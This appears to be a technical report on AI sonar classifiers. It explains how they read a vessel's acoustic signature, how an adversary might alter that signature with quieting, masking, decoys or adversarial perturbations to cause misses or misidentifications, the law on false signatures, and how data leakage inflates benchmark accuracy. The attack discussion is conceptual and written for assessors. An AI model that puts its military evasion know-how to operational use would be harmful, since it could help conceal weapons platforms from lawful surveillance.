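# Altering a Submarine's Acoustic Signature to Fool AI Sonar Classifiers

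## How sonar classifiers recognise a vessel by its sound

A sonar classifier is a computer program that takes a recording of underwater sound and names the kind of vessel that most probably made it. Experienced operators have traditionally done this work. *A survey on machine learning in ship radiated noise* (Hummel, van der Mei and Bhulai, 2024) calls the manual method slow, costly and prone to human error. Navies are now trying machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from labelled examples. In July 2026 the US Navy tested one such system, Lockheed Martin's SensorMAX, during an exercise near Hawaii (Peck, 2026, *US Navy tests AI powered submarine hunter*).

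A sonar classifier analyses a vessel's acoustic signature, the pattern of sound by which a listener can recognise the vessel's type or even its identity. If someone could change that pattern in the right way, the classifier might miss a submarine or mistake it for a merchant ship. Whether this is possible depends on what a signature consists of and how the classifier processes it.

### Passive and active sonar

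Active sonar sends a pulse of sound into the water and records the echo. The delay before the echo returns gives the distance to whatever reflected it. Passive sonar only listens. Its hydrophones (underwater microphones) turn sound already in the water, such as the noise of a submarine's propeller, engines and pumps, into an electrical signal. The U.S. Navy notes in its public explanation of sonar that a ship that only listens does not give away its own position. But a very quiet submarine makes too little sound for this method to work well, and the Navy says passive sonar is "no longer adequate in locating new, quieter submarines".

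According to *How is sound used to find submarines?*, from the educational website DOSITS, the US Navy began laying SOSUS, a network of hydrophone arrays on the seabed, in the early 1950s. By the early 1980s, SOSUS was estimated to be able to locate a Russian missile submarine to within 93 km. By the end of that decade, Soviet nuclear submarines had become much harder to follow at long range. Modern diesel-electric submarines are also difficult to hear.

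A submarine that changes its own noise can mislead only passive sonar, because active sonar relies on echoes, which depend on the hull rather than on machinery noise.

Passive listening involves two separate judgements. Detection is the decision that some sound in the water comes from a vessel at all. Classification is the decision about which kind of vessel it is. Both depend on how far the sound stands out from the background, which the passive sonar equation expresses in decibels:

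SNR = SL − TL − (NL − AG)

SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio at the receiver. The source level (SL) is the strength of the sound at the vessel, and the transmission loss (TL) is how much the sound weakens on its way to the receiver. The noise level (NL) is the background sound of the sea, and the array gain (AG) is how much combining several hydrophones reduces that background. For a single hydrophone, AG is zero. Hummel and colleagues give source levels of around 140 dB for a small fishing vessel and around 195 dB for an oil tanker. Because decibels are logarithmic, this 55 dB gap means the tanker emits roughly 300,000 times as much sound power.

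Classification usually needs a better signal than detection. One strong frequency above the noise may be enough to show that a vessel is there, but telling a tug from a tanker takes several features. Some classifiers combine the two tasks by including "background" as a class, so they miss a ship when they label its sound as background.

### The parts of a signature

Engines, pumps and generators turn at steady rates and produce tonals, which are narrow frequencies that stay constant as long as the machine's speed does. Hummel and colleagues place machinery noise between 20 and 1,000 Hz. The propeller adds its own tonals and a broad hiss. Much of the hiss comes from cavitation, in which vapour bubbles form and collapse where the blades lower the water pressure. Cavitation accounts for 80–85% of all noise in the survey's figures for ships, but that share may not hold for a submarine because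 the pressure at depth suppresses the bubbles.

Water moving over the hull makes flow noise, but published accounts differ on its frequency range. Hummel and colleagues give 5–10 Hz. *Mitigation of multi-path propagation artefacts in acoustic targets with adaptive cepstral filtering* (Domingos, Santos and colleagues, 2025) describes a broadband sound that shifts between middle and high frequencies with the ship's speed. The broadband description is probably safer, because turbulent water makes sound over a wide band.

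A vessel's speed also changes the frequencies of its propeller's tonals. If a five-bladed propeller turns at 120 revolutions a minute, the shaft rate is 120 ÷ 60 = 2 Hz. Five blades pass any fixed point during each turn, so the blade rate is 5 × 2 = 10 Hz. Further lines can appear at multiples of the blade rate, such as 20 Hz and 30 Hz. If the vessel slows to 90 revolutions a minute, the shaft rate falls to 1.5 Hz and the blade rate to 7.5 Hz. Every line tied to the shaft drops in frequency by a quarter, while the line from a generator running at constant speed stays the same. The blade rate is still five times the shaft rate, so a listener who can measure both can work out the number of blades.

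A useful classifier has to give the same answer for many versions of one vessel's signature, because the sound that reaches a hydrophone varies with the vessel's speed, its state of repair and the water in between. A US Navy captain said in DVIDS's *Sonar Provides "Window to the World" for Submariners, Captain Says* that such classifications are in some cases "a lot like fingerprints", though a vessel's signature is less constant than a fingerprint.

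### From a recording to a list of probabilities

*Guiding the underwater acoustic target recognition with interpretable contrastive learning* (Xie, Ren and Xu, 2024) describes a typical processing chain. An array of hydrophones picks up the sound, and a computer combines their signals to favour sound from one direction. The computer then cuts the resulting single track into 30-second pieces, each overlapping the next by 15 seconds.

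A recorded sound wave is a long list of pressure values, in which the separate tonals are hard to pick out. The short-time Fourier transform separates them. It divides the 30-second piece into short frames, here 1,199 of them, each 50 milliseconds long and starting 25 milliseconds after the one before, and calculates how much of the sound in each frame lies at each frequency. The results, set side by side, form a spectrogram, an image with time along one axis, frequency along the other, and brightness showing sound power. A steady tonal appears as a line along the time axis, and the beat of a propeller as regular brightening and dimming across a wide band of frequencies.

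The frame length limits the detail in the image, because a Fourier transform separates frequencies in steps of one divided by the frame length. For a 50-millisecond frame, each step is 20 Hz. The example propeller's shaft rate of 2 Hz and blade rate of 10 Hz are both below the first step, so neither can appear as a separate line. But the image has 40 frames per second, enough to show a hiss growing louder and softer ten times a second, so the blade rate still appears as a rhythm. Longer frames would make the lines visible but would blur this rhythm.

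The next step converts power to decibels using the formula 10 × log₁₀(P/P₀), where P is the power at one point of the image and P₀ is a fixed reference. Each tenfold increase in power adds 10 dB. Without this compression, a faint tonal would disappear beside loud propeller noise. *UniqueShip* (Hashemi, Stout and colleagues, 2026) uses spectrograms with a range of 90 dB, so the strongest power the image can represent is a billion times the weakest.

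Many systems also change the spacing of the frequencies. A mel-spectrogram uses the mel scale, which imitates human hearing and gives more room to low frequencies:

mel(f) = 2595 × log₁₀(1 + f/700)

The range from 100 to 200 Hz spans about 133 mels, while the range from 5,000 to 5,100 Hz spans only about 20. A bank of filters adds up the power in each band of the mel scale; Xie and colleagues use 300 filters. The scale is based on human hearing and wasn't designed for ships, but it gives more room to low frequencies, where much of what distinguishes ships lies. Mel-spectrograms gave better results than plain spectrograms in every comparison Hashemi and colleagues made. Mel filtering cannot restore detail that short frames have already blurred.

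The program then processes the sound as an image. A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, the computer compares the network's output with the correct label and repeatedly adjusts the parameters a little to reduce the error. One common kind, the convolutional network, slides small filters over the image. Early filters respond to simple local patterns, such as edges or short lines, and later layers combine these into larger patterns. Hashemi and colleagues even start from networks that other researchers trained on ordinary photographs. They resize each spectrogram to a square of 224 or 256 pixels a side, add two new layers at the end of the network, and continue the training on ship sounds.

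The network ends with one score for each class. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. For example, if a recording scores 2.0 for tug, 1.0 for cargo ship, 0.1 for tanker and −1.0 for passenger ship, the probabilities are 64%, 23%, 10% and 3%, and the network classifies the vessel as a tug.

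These probabilities always add up to 100%, whatever the recording contains. A network with only those four classes cannot output "submarine" or "none of these". Given the sound of a submarine, it would still divide the 100% among tug, cargo ship, tanker and passenger ship, and might give one of them a high probability. An engineer can add a rule that rejects doubtful cases, but softmax does not include one.

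Xie and colleagues used class activation mapping, which colours a spectrogram according to how much each region contributed to the network's prediction. The largest contributions came from steady lines at low frequencies and periodic modulation at high frequencies.

### What operators read from LOFAR and DEMON displays

Sonar operators have long used a separate display for each of those features. One is LOFAR (low-frequency analysis and recording), a spectrogram of the low frequencies that is fine enough to show narrow lines and how they change over time. An operator compares the set of lines with those of known machinery. Lines that bend together suggest a change of speed, and a line that stops suggests that somebody has switched off a machine.

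DEMON, short for detection of envelope modulation on noise, reveals the propeller's rhythm. It takes a band of broadband noise, traces how the loudness rises and falls, and applies a Fourier transform to that trace. For the propeller in the example, the hiss might lie at hundreds or thousands of hertz, but the DEMON display would show lines at 2 Hz and 10 Hz. The operator can tell from these lines that the propeller turns at 120 revolutions a minute and has five blades.

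Either display can also serve as the input to a neural network. *UA-Bench* (2026) notes that researchers used both spectra to identify individual ships in QiandaoEar22, a dataset of recordings from a Chinese lake. Hummel and colleagues cite a 2020 comparison, using three convolutional networks, in which LOFAR separated the ships better than DEMON did. The practical difference between an operator and a network is that an operator can point to the line that decided the identification, while a network returns probabilities, and a heat map like Xie and colleagues' is only a rough guide to the reasons behind them.

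### ShipsEar and DeepShip

Most published classifiers rely on a small number of public recordings. ShipsEar, the most widely used dataset in the field, has 90 recordings, about three hours in all, of nearby boats in shallow water. They come from the Atlantic coast of Spain near the port of Vigo, where the water is at most 45 metres deep. For each recording, the University of Vigo lists details such as the wind, the depth of the sea and the approximate distance to the vessel, which it gives in bands from under 50 metres to over 150.

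*Adversarial multi-task underwater acoustic target recognition* (2024) lists eleven vessel types in ShipsEar: dredgers, fishing boats, motorboats, mussel boats, ocean liners, passenger ships, ro-ro ships (which carry vehicles), sailboats, pilot ships, trawlers and tugs. A twelfth class holds natural noise. Researchers often merge the types into broader classes. *Underwater Target Recognition based on Multi-Decision LOFAR Spectrum Enhancement* (2021), for instance, puts trawlers, tugs and dredgers in one class. The dataset also has limited variety. *Open-Set Vessel Re-Identification from Underwater Ship-Radiated Noise* (2026) counts 58 named vessels, only 12 of which appear in more than one recording. Those repeat recordings were mostly made within minutes of each other, as the vessel came in, waited and left.

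The *DeepShip* dataset (Irfan, Jiangbin and colleagues, 2021) contains 47 hours and 4 minutes of sound from 265 ships, recorded between May 2016 and October 2018 in the Strait of Georgia, a busy channel near Vancouver. It includes sound only from periods when a single ship was within two kilometres of the hydrophone. The labels come from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), the radio broadcasts in which ships report their identity, type and position. The best network tested in the paper reached an accuracy of 77.53%.

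DeepShip's four classes have similar amounts of sound but very different numbers of ships. Hashemi and colleagues count 133 tankers, 69 cargo ships, 46 passenger ships and only 17 tugs. The tugs supply more than eleven hours of sound, or about 40 minutes each, compared with less than six minutes for each tanker. With so few tugs, a network can do well by memorising individual boats, especially where there is data leakage, an overlap between training and test data that makes measured accuracy too high.

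Neither dataset has a submarine class, and newer, much larger collections do not obviously fill the gap. *ONCship* (Cao, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) presents 4,521 hours of sound with 22 vessel types. One type is "Military", with 3,834 ten-second clips, or almost eleven hours, but none is for submarines. This is hard to avoid when a collection takes its labels from AIS. AIS works by radio, which barely penetrates seawater, and a submerged submarine has good reason not to transmit its position anyway, so it will go unlabelled even if it passes the hydrophone. Navies have their own recordings but do not publish them as benchmarks.

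Experiments on the public datasets ShipsEar and DeepShip cannot measure how often a classifier misses a submarine or mistakes one for something else. They can test whether slight changes to a sound cause a network that classifies spectrograms to make errors, and a navy's classifier that works in the same way could share any weakness they find. However, error rates for tugs and tankers within two kilometres of a hydrophone are a poor estimate for a submarine, which is built to be quiet, operates at depth, and may produce a signal that barely rises above the background.

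### Adversarial perturbation and distribution shift

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that, unlike ordinary noise, is chosen to make a classifier give a wrong answer. The random noise that Xie, Chen and Xu (2023) added to ship recordings in *Advancing Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition via Adaptive Data Pruning and Smoothness-Inducing Regularization*, for example, was meant to make a classifier more stable during training. An adversary looks for the change to which the classifier is most sensitive, perhaps a faint extra line at one frequency. This change can be much weaker than the random noise needed to cause the same errors.

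Distribution shift is a difference between a classifier's training data and the data it receives in use. A worn bearing or a different seabed can cause it without any adversary. Hummel, Bhulai and colleagues (2026), in *Linear probing enables Ship-Radiated Noise recognition with pretrained audio embeddings*, warn that models trained on today's small labelled datasets may not work on new ships or in other waters. A navy could also cause a shift on purpose. A submarine with a new propeller has a new blade rate, and a classifier trained on the old sound may fail on the new one even if the propeller was not designed to fool it.

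## Defining the threat: what could be changed, by whom and to what end

To judge whether an adversary could fool its sonar classifier, a navy first has to define "fool". Security engineers do this with a threat model, which states what the adversary might change, what error the adversary wants, and how much the adversary knows and controls. Claims made without one are hard to test. Natasha Bajema's *Rewriting the Rules of Submarine Stealth* (Foreign Policy, jointly with IEEE Spectrum, 2024) suggests that "slight tweaks" to a submarine's signature might make an algorithm miss the vessel or misidentify it. Whether that is true might depend on the classifier, and on whether the adversary can edit a recording on a computer or, like a submarine crew, can only make sounds in the sea.

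### Changing the submarine's own sound or adding another source

The oldest way to change a signature is to remove sound from it. According to Foreign Policy, American Virginia-class submarines have rubber tiles on the hull, materials that damp the vibration of engines and turbines, and a pump-jet in place of an open propeller. Crews also monitor their own noise from day to day. "We live and die by self-noise", writes a submariner for the Royal Australian Navy's Sea Power Centre. So a crew probably knows its submarine's signature fairly well, as it would need to before altering it deliberately.

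Submarine quieting may be nearing its limit. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told *Foreign Policy* that physics and mechanical design now hinder large further reductions in noise, and that those still possible cost too much. *The US submarine force should be silent no more* (Clark, 2023), an opinion article, argues that American submarines will have to generate noise and hide in it.

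A crew can also change speed, which moves every line tied to the propeller shaft, but this gains little against a classifier whose training data include that speed. Adding sound gives more freedom, though the location of the source matters. A loudspeaker on the hull sends its sound from the same direction as the submarine's own noise, so the two arrive mixed, but it makes a vessel that relies on being quiet louder. A separate vehicle avoids that problem, but an array of hydrophones can tell directions apart and may separate the vehicle's sound from the submarine's. Hudson Institute's *Fighting into the Bastions*, by Clark and Timothy Walton, argues for separate vehicles, in the form of small uncrewed craft that carry jammers or decoys and operate near the enemy's sonar arrays, well away from the submarine they protect.

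The idea of making a submarine sound like a whale comes from Bajema's article. In it, Scott Minium, a former commander at the US Navy's Submarine Squadron 15 in Guam, suggested changing submarines' acoustic signatures and gave an example: "We could make active sonar waves of submarines sound identical to whales." "Active sonar waves" most naturally means the pulses that a submarine sends out. Making these pulses sound like a whale would disguise the submarine's search for others, but it would not change the machinery and propeller noise that a passive classifier analyses.

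Published research on imitating whales also concerns deliberate transmissions. Hakai Magazine reports that Chinese teams have proposed replacing the sonar pulse with a sperm whale's click, so that the target does not realise it is being tracked. Maritime Magazines' *Chirps, Clicks, and Neural Nets* describes imitating marine animals as a way to hide underwater messages.

### The error the adversary wants

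An adversary can target detection, so that the system reports nothing (a miss), or classification, so that it reports a vessel of the wrong class (a misidentification). If the software alerts an operator only when it finds a submarine, a submarine labelled as a cargo ship also goes unnoticed.

The adversary may want one particular wrong label or accept any wrong label. Getting a particular one generally takes a larger or better-chosen change. In the four-class softmax example, the score for "tug" was 1.0 above that for "cargo ship" and 3.0 above that for "passenger ship". An adversary who only wants to avoid the label "tug" has to close the gap of 1.0, while one who wants the label "passenger ship" has to close the gap of 3.0.

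The false identity also has to make sense. A mussel boat in the middle of the Pacific would attract attention, and a cargo ship that doesn't appear on radar or send an AIS signal might too.

Minium's claim that a submarine "is safe from detection" if the listener cannot classify its signature holds only where the software discards sounds it cannot classify. A navy may well send an aircraft to investigate an unknown contact. It can also use active sonar, which might simplify both detection and classification, according to European Security & Defence (2025). Ships use active sonar only intermittently, because a submarine can hear the pulse and locate the sender.

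A third possible error is the false alarm, a report of a submarine where there is none. P.W. Singer of the think tank New America told Foreign Policy that navies could flood an area with false signatures, exposing the hunters who chase them and perhaps causing those hunters to use up their weapons. An assessor who counts only misses and misidentifications would overlook this tactic.

### What the adversary knows and controls

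In a white-box attack, the adversary knows the classifier's internal parameters and can use much the same calculation as in training, but holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the sound to increase the error. In a black-box attack, the adversary does not know the parameters.

The term "black-box" covers two different situations. In the first, an attacker can submit sounds to the classifier, read its answers and improve a perturbation by trial and error. In the second, a submarine crew cannot see the enemy's display, and its only feedback is whether a ship or aircraft comes looking. The crew would have to build a perturbation against its own model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the enemy's model.

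An adversary could make a reasonable guess at which recordings a classifier was trained on, because navies collect one another's acoustic signatures. Blog of the APA (2026), from the American Philosophical Association, mentions multinational exercises as an opportunity to collect them. The classifier may soon change, however. *Lockheed Martin, US Navy test AI-powered SensorMAX sonar at RIMPAC 26* (Singsit, 2026) describes the system that the US Navy tested near Hawaii as retrainable, so even a stolen copy of such a model could be out of date by the time a submarine used it.

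An adversary's access is separate from its knowledge. An adversary with logical access can edit the data that the classifier receives. Singer imagines a country taking over an enemy's sensor network and feeding it false signals while the network still appears to work normally. The adversary could also contaminate the training examples, which is called data poisoning. Clark thinks this would probably require physical access to the hardware, because firewalls protect such systems. An adversary with physical access would also have cruder options, such as deleting the contact.

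With physical access, the adversary can influence only the sound the hydrophones pick up. That sound passes through the water and then the listener's processing, and the submarine's crew controls neither. A simulation at the Naval Postgraduate School examined this step.

For an assessor, the worst case is an attacker with white-box knowledge and logical access. A classifier that withstands this attacker will probably also withstand changes of the same size from a submarine crew that knows less and can do less. If the classifier fails, the test proves that a damaging change exists, but not that a crew could find it and deliver it through the sea.

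### How adversarial perturbation compares with older deception

Navies had ways of deceiving sonar long before anyone trained a neural network on it. The passive sonar equation shows how these differ from an adversarial perturbation. Suppose, with figures invented for the example, that a submarine has a source level of 120 dB, that the sound loses 60 dB on its way, that the background is 65 dB and that the array gain is 10 dB:

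SNR = 120 − 60 − (65 − 10) = 5 dB

If the submarine becomes 10 dB quieter, the signal-to-noise ratio falls to −5 dB. Masking noise that raises the background from 65 to 75 dB has the same effect, but this is a tenfold increase in noise power, which the masking source has to sustain across all the frequencies the listener uses. If the noise comes from a single direction, the array can suppress part of it, so the source has to be even louder.

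An adversarial perturbation barely changes this ratio. If the added sound is 20 dB weaker than the submarine's own, it has a hundredth of the power and raises the total by about 0.04 dB, so any effect has to come from the pattern it makes in the spectrogram. But a perturbation that is small relative to the vessel's own sound can be lost in the background noise. The submarine in the example stands 5 dB above the background, so a perturbation 20 dB weaker would arrive 15 dB below the background and might leave no usable trace. For a noisy ship 30 dB above the background, the same relative change would arrive 10 dB above it. Faint perturbations are therefore harder to deliver from a submarine, which is quiet, than from a louder vessel.

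Mimicry needs about as much sound as the imitated vessel would make. The technique exists at least for training. In *The Use of False Acoustic Signatures by Submarines*, Yoga, an Indonesian naval officer and doctoral researcher in international law, reports that navies use uncrewed underwater vehicles to simulate submarines in exercises. Yoga names two American devices. The EMATT, an expendable mobile training target, fits this description. The AN/SLQ-25 "Nixie" is a poor example, because surface ships tow it as a decoy to draw torpedoes away from themselves, so it has to resemble a surface ship. Yoga adds that Russia "reportedly" has similar technology, which is weak evidence of what any Russian decoy can do.

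| Kind of deception | How much sound it needs | Does it fool people as well as machines? | Does it depend on the particular model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quieting | None; it removes sound | Yes, once the signal sinks into the background | Hardly; a more sensitive system may still hear the vessel |
| Masking noise | A great deal, over a wide band | Yes, but people notice the noise itself | Hardly |
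| Mimicry by decoys | About as much as the imitated vessel | Yes, if the imitation is good | A little; the listener has to know the imitated signature |
| Adversarial perturbation | Possibly very little, if it can be heard above the sea | Usually not | Strongly, unless it transfers |

Real deceptions can combine the typical cases in the table. For instance, a decoy might play a recording of a merchant ship with a perturbation added. Listeners can also differ in how easily an imitation fools them. According to Hakai Magazine, whales and dolphins in earlier experiments seemed to quickly recognise artificial sounds.

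The column on people matters most for how a navy uses its classifier. A perturbation that affects only the network achieves little if an experienced operator listens to every contact, because the operator still hears a submarine. But if the software decides which sounds reach an operator, nobody may ever listen to a sound it misclassified.

### The 2022 proposal to deceive sonar algorithms

An article in the May 2022 issue of *Proceedings*, the magazine of the U.S. Naval Institute, proposed that the US Navy use this weakness. It starts from dazzle camouflage, the bold patterns painted on Allied ships in the First World War to confuse German submarine captains, and discusses ways to confuse an algorithm instead. Most of these are ways to fool cameras with paint, markings and removable structures that change a ship's outline.

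For sonar, the article proposes that submarines and uncrewed underwater vehicles change the frequencies they emit. They would also send out "deception sounds", but only when necessary, such as near enemy ships or fixed sensors. An uncrewed vehicle could serve as a decoy while a submarine approached its target. In this report's terms, changing the frequencies alters the vessel's own signature, while loud deception sounds would mask it. A deception sound would be an adversarial perturbation only if it were faint and chosen to exploit a classifier's errors.

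The article reports no test on sonar and takes its evidence from other fields. According to the article, researchers used a few pieces of tape to make a Tesla misread a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, specially made glasses led a face-recognition program to identify the wearer as Brad Pitt, and small sounds added to songs made a speech recogniser detect the phrase "open the door". The songs are the closest parallel because they show that a learned system for sound can be fooled in this way. But a song is a strong, clean signal, while a submarine's noise may have crossed many kilometres of water before it reaches a hydrophone that the crew cannot locate.

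The U.S. Naval Institute article is more careful about what the deceiver would know. It expects a navy to have access to neither the enemy's model nor its predictions, and recommends building "best-guess" models and deceiving those. This is a sensible plan for a black-box attack without feedback, but its success depends entirely on transfer, meaning that whatever deceives the best-guess models also deceives the enemy's. The article makes a reasonable case for doing experiments but reports none, and it offers no evidence of transfer.

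### Imitating a neutral vessel: ruse or perfidy

Some of these deceptions might be illegal in war. The law of armed conflict permits ruses, which mislead an enemy, but prohibits perfidy. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1994) defines perfidy as leading an adversary to believe that it is legally entitled to protection, or legally obliged to grant it, with the intent to betray that belief. An example is pretending to surrender and then firing. The manual is a restatement by experts and does not bind states as a treaty would, but it is one of the main guides to this part of the law. It applies the same rules to submarines as to surface ships.

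Altering a submarine's signature raises a legal difficulty when the submarine pretends to be another vessel. Quieting resembles camouflage, and masking noise doesn't suggest a false identity, so neither raises this difficulty. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, in the text given by the Case Matrix Network, lists feigning protected status through the signs, emblems or uniforms of neutral states as an example of perfidy. The Protocol leaves in place an old exception for naval war, which lets a warship sail under a false flag, even a neutral one, as long as it shows its own before it attacks.

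Yoga argues that an acoustic signature serves the same purpose underwater as a flag does on the surface. By that analogy, a submarine could imitate a neutral submarine while it travels or hides, but would have to reveal its true signature before firing. The analogy is attractive because it preserves the flag rule's purpose of letting the target know, at the last moment, who is attacking. One objection is that the exception developed around flags because surface ships could not hide, whereas a submerged submarine is already hidden and has less need of a false identity. The exception does not extend to military aircraft, which the San Remo Manual forbids from feigning civilian or neutral status at any time.

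Even if the rule applies, a crew might be unable to obey it. Sailors can raise a flag in seconds, but Yoga points out that changing a submarine's signature may mean shutting down machinery, altering speed or using an external device. If the false sound comes from a loudspeaker or an uncrewed vehicle, the crew can switch it off, but the submarine's own noise may be far too faint for the target to hear, so the target still would not know who was there. To identify itself, the submarine would have to make a loud, recognisable sound just before firing, which would give away its position.

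There is a similar dispute about lights at sea. Lee (2022) quotes the US Navy's legal handbook, which lists "deceptive lighting" among permitted ruses, and a critic who considers it perfidy when a ship uses it to carry out an attack. State practice does not settle the matter for sound. *The Silent Service* (Christopher Hart and David Wallace, Lieber Institute, 2025) counts only three submarine attacks on warships between the Second World War and early 2025, all at short range. A submarine has since sunk the frigate Dena, a case that the Blog of the APA discusses. Yoga finds no state practice on false signatures and regards the question as open.

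Yoga is less worried about protected civilian vessels because submarines are never hospital ships, but this overlooks the imitation of surface ships. The San Remo Manual forbids warships to simulate certain vessels at any time, and its list includes passenger ships carrying civilians but not cargo ships. "Passenger ship" is a class in both ShipsEar and DeepShip, so an adversary's choice of false class could decide whether the deception is lawful. A decoy that plays the sound of a ferry would probably fall under the ban. It is much less clear whether the ban covers a perturbation that makes a network classify a submarine as a passenger ship while any human listener would still hear a submarine, a case the manual's drafters had no reason to consider in 1994.

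Under the San Remo Manual, the listening side also has a duty to take all feasible measures, when planning an attack, to find out whether the target is military. Hart and Wallace explain that a modern submarine commander often has to do this by sound alone, because raising a periscope near a capable enemy is too dangerous. False signatures make this harder, since a commander might trust a fake neutral signature and wait too long, or might fire on a real neutral submarine after learning that such signatures can be faked.

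## Measuring accuracy on new ships and in new waters

An attack test measures how many errors a chosen change adds to those a classifier already makes, so an assessor first has to know how often the classifier is wrong when nobody is trying to fool it. Suppose it correctly identifies 95 of 100 recordings in the laboratory, 62 of 100 from ships that were not in its training data, and 60 of 100 at sea with a perturbation added. The perturbation then added only about two errors. An assessor who compared the result at sea with the laboratory result alone would wrongly attribute 35 errors to the perturbation.

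Reported accuracy on DeepShip's four classes ranges from below 60% to 99%, and much of the difference comes from how researchers divided the recordings between training and testing.

### How test sounds leak into training

Researchers usually cut recordings into short pieces to give a network more training examples. A 10-minute recording cut into 5-second pieces yields 120 of them. Suppose 70% of the pieces are then randomly assigned to training and 30% to testing. For a test piece from the middle of the recording, the chance that both neighbouring pieces are also in the test set is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, or 9%. In the other 91% of cases, the network has trained on sound from a few seconds earlier or later, with the same ship at the same speed and distance, in the same water. The chance that all 119 other pieces land in the test set is 0.3 to the power 119, so the network has almost certainly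 trained on some part of the same recording. If the pieces overlap, a random split can even put identical sound in both sets.

Splitting a dataset by whole recordings keeps the training and test sets from sharing audio, but the same ship can still appear in both. Hu, Ding and Jiang (2026), in *Multi-Spectrogram Test-Time Adaptation*, split DeepShip this way and then looked up the vessels' names. Of the 92 test recordings they could match to a name, 68 (74%) came from vessels that were also in the training data.

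Some collections contain more than one recording of the same ship's passage. *Open-Set Vessel Re-Identification from Underwater Ship-Radiated Noise* describes an audit of IARA, a Brazilian dataset whose catalogue gives no station or time for its recordings. The audit compared the audio itself and found that 115 recordings set aside for testing came from only 99 separate passages. Merging the duplicates lowered the apparent success rate at identifying individual ships by 16 to 21 percentage points, more than the difference between any two methods in the study.

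Readers often cannot tell which kind of split produced an accuracy figure. According to *Unraveling Complex Data Diversity in Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition* (2024), almost no earlier study had disclosed its split. In *Lightweight Underwater Acoustic Vessel Classification for Embedded Deployment*, Soti, Sone and colleagues (2026) reached 99% on ShipsEar with a very small network, but acknowledge that they could not determine which recording each piece came from. In *From Human Speech to Ocean Signals*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) adapted a speech-recognition model to ships and reached 99.3% on DeepShip. Their clip counts divide almost exactly 80:10:10 within every class, which suggests that they split individual clips rather than recordings. Some attack experiments, such as those of Feng and colleagues on small changes to spectrograms, also use random splits.

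### UniqueShip and the cost of separating the ships

Hashemi and colleagues published UniqueShip in September 2026 to deal with this problem, with funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The dataset holds 2,460 hours of sound from 4,218 vessels and 977 hours of background, recorded between May 2016 and November 2023 by two hydrophones about 100 metres down in the Strait of Georgia. Sound counts as background only if no ship is within 8 km.

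The dataset keeps all sound from one vessel, which the researchers identify by the number in its AIS broadcasts, in the same part of the split. It also keeps all background sound from one day together, because the noise of the sea changes slowly. The dataset includes its splits so that everyone can test on the same ones.

The researchers then applied these rules to two older datasets, DeepShip and VTUAD (Vessel Type Underwater Acoustic Data). VTUAD has DeepShip's four classes plus background, in one-second clips from the same strait. They trained an image-recognition network called Swin on a random split and on one that kept all of each ship's recordings in the same subset. They repeated each experiment with five different divisions and averaged the results. The accuracies with mel-spectrograms as input were as follows:

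| Dataset | Random split | Ships kept apart | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepShip | 71.0% | 58.8% | 12.2 |
| VTUAD (ships within 4 km) | 88.8% | 41.6% | 47.2 |
| UniqueShip (five classes) | 82.6% | 66.5% | 16.1 |

Plain spectrograms gave similar differences. The split that VTUAD's creators supply gave 89.3%, about the same as a random one.

VTUAD's large drop probably has two causes. Its random split scattered single seconds of audio between the training and test sets, while DeepShip's kept whole files together. This version of VTUAD also has only 93 ships, five of them tankers, so when no ship can be in both sets, the network has to learn what tankers sound like from about four ships. The 41.6% result is valid, but it reflects a shortage of ships as well as the difficulty of the task.

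Accuracy measured on new ships also varies more when the dataset contains few ships. DeepShip's 58.8% had a spread of 7.7 points across the five divisions, compared with 2.9 points for the random split. The test part holds a tenth of DeepShip's 17 tugs, which is only one or two boats, so a single unusual tug can change the figure. An assessor who receives a result from only one division should ask for results from others.

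Leakage can also change which network looks best. On the random split of UniqueShip, the ViT network beat Swin by 83.7% to 82.6%. When no ship appeared in both the training and test data, Swin led by 66.5% to 65.0%. The gaps are small, but a buyer relying on the random split would have chosen the network that did slightly worse on new ships.

More data improves accuracy mainly when it includes new ships. Doubling the number of vessels raised accuracy by 2.4 to 2.6 points, while doubling the hours of sound raised it by 0.8 to 1.3 points. If each doubling of vessels kept adding the same amount, going from 66.5% to 90% would take about two million vessels, which is more than nine doublings of the 3,175 in the five-class set. Navies cannot do this for submarines, because only a few hundred exist.

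### Splitting by date

A navy trains a classifier on past recordings and uses it on future ones. In *The Computation of Generalized Embeddings for Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition*, Hummel, Gansekoele and colleagues (2025) imitated this by training on DeepShip recordings up to November 2017 and testing on those from December 2017 onwards. Almost 60% of the test samples came from ships absent from the training data. The best network reached 63.1% accuracy, and most of the others scored between 50% and 61%. When the researchers split the recordings at random instead, two of their three baseline networks scored clearly higher on DeepShip. They attribute this to fewer new ships in the test data and a smaller seasonal difference between the training and test recordings.

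With a date split, about 40% of the test samples still come from ships in the training set. A vessel split can still put recordings made in the same day's sea conditions in both the training and test sets, and Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that their vessel recordings may have this problem. Cao and colleagues avoided both problems on DeepShip by using the same cut-off date and letting no ship appear in both sets. Their best result was 62.5%. The networks differ too much for a close comparison, but with careful splits most of the better ones classify roughly 60–70% of samples from these four classes correctly.

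Whether testing on a ship from the training data counts as leakage depends on the task. A navy may want to recognise a particular submarine it has recorded before. Earlier recordings of that boat then belong in the training data, provided that the test recording comes from a separate encounter. Accuracy on this task is also far below 99%. Cao and colleagues tested a network on 50 ships, using voyages at least six hours apart, and it identified the right ship 53% of the time. In *Open-Set Vessel Re-Identification from Underwater Ship-Radiated Noise*, which used 40 ships and only separate passages, the right ship ranked first in 25% of searches. An automatic comparison of tonals, with no neural network, ranked it first in 26%.

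### What differs from one encounter to the next

With leakage removed, the remaining errors come from real differences between the training and test sounds. Several of these differences usually occur together, and researchers have separately measured the accuracy lost to only some of them.

The best-documented drop in accuracy is the one on new vessels. Hu and colleagues sorted their DeepShip test clips by whether the vessel was in the training data. Their system chose the right vessel type out of three for 87.9% of the clips from familiar vessels and 65.1% of those from new ones. Both groups went through the same simulated sea conditions, so most of the 23-point gap probably comes from the vessels themselves.

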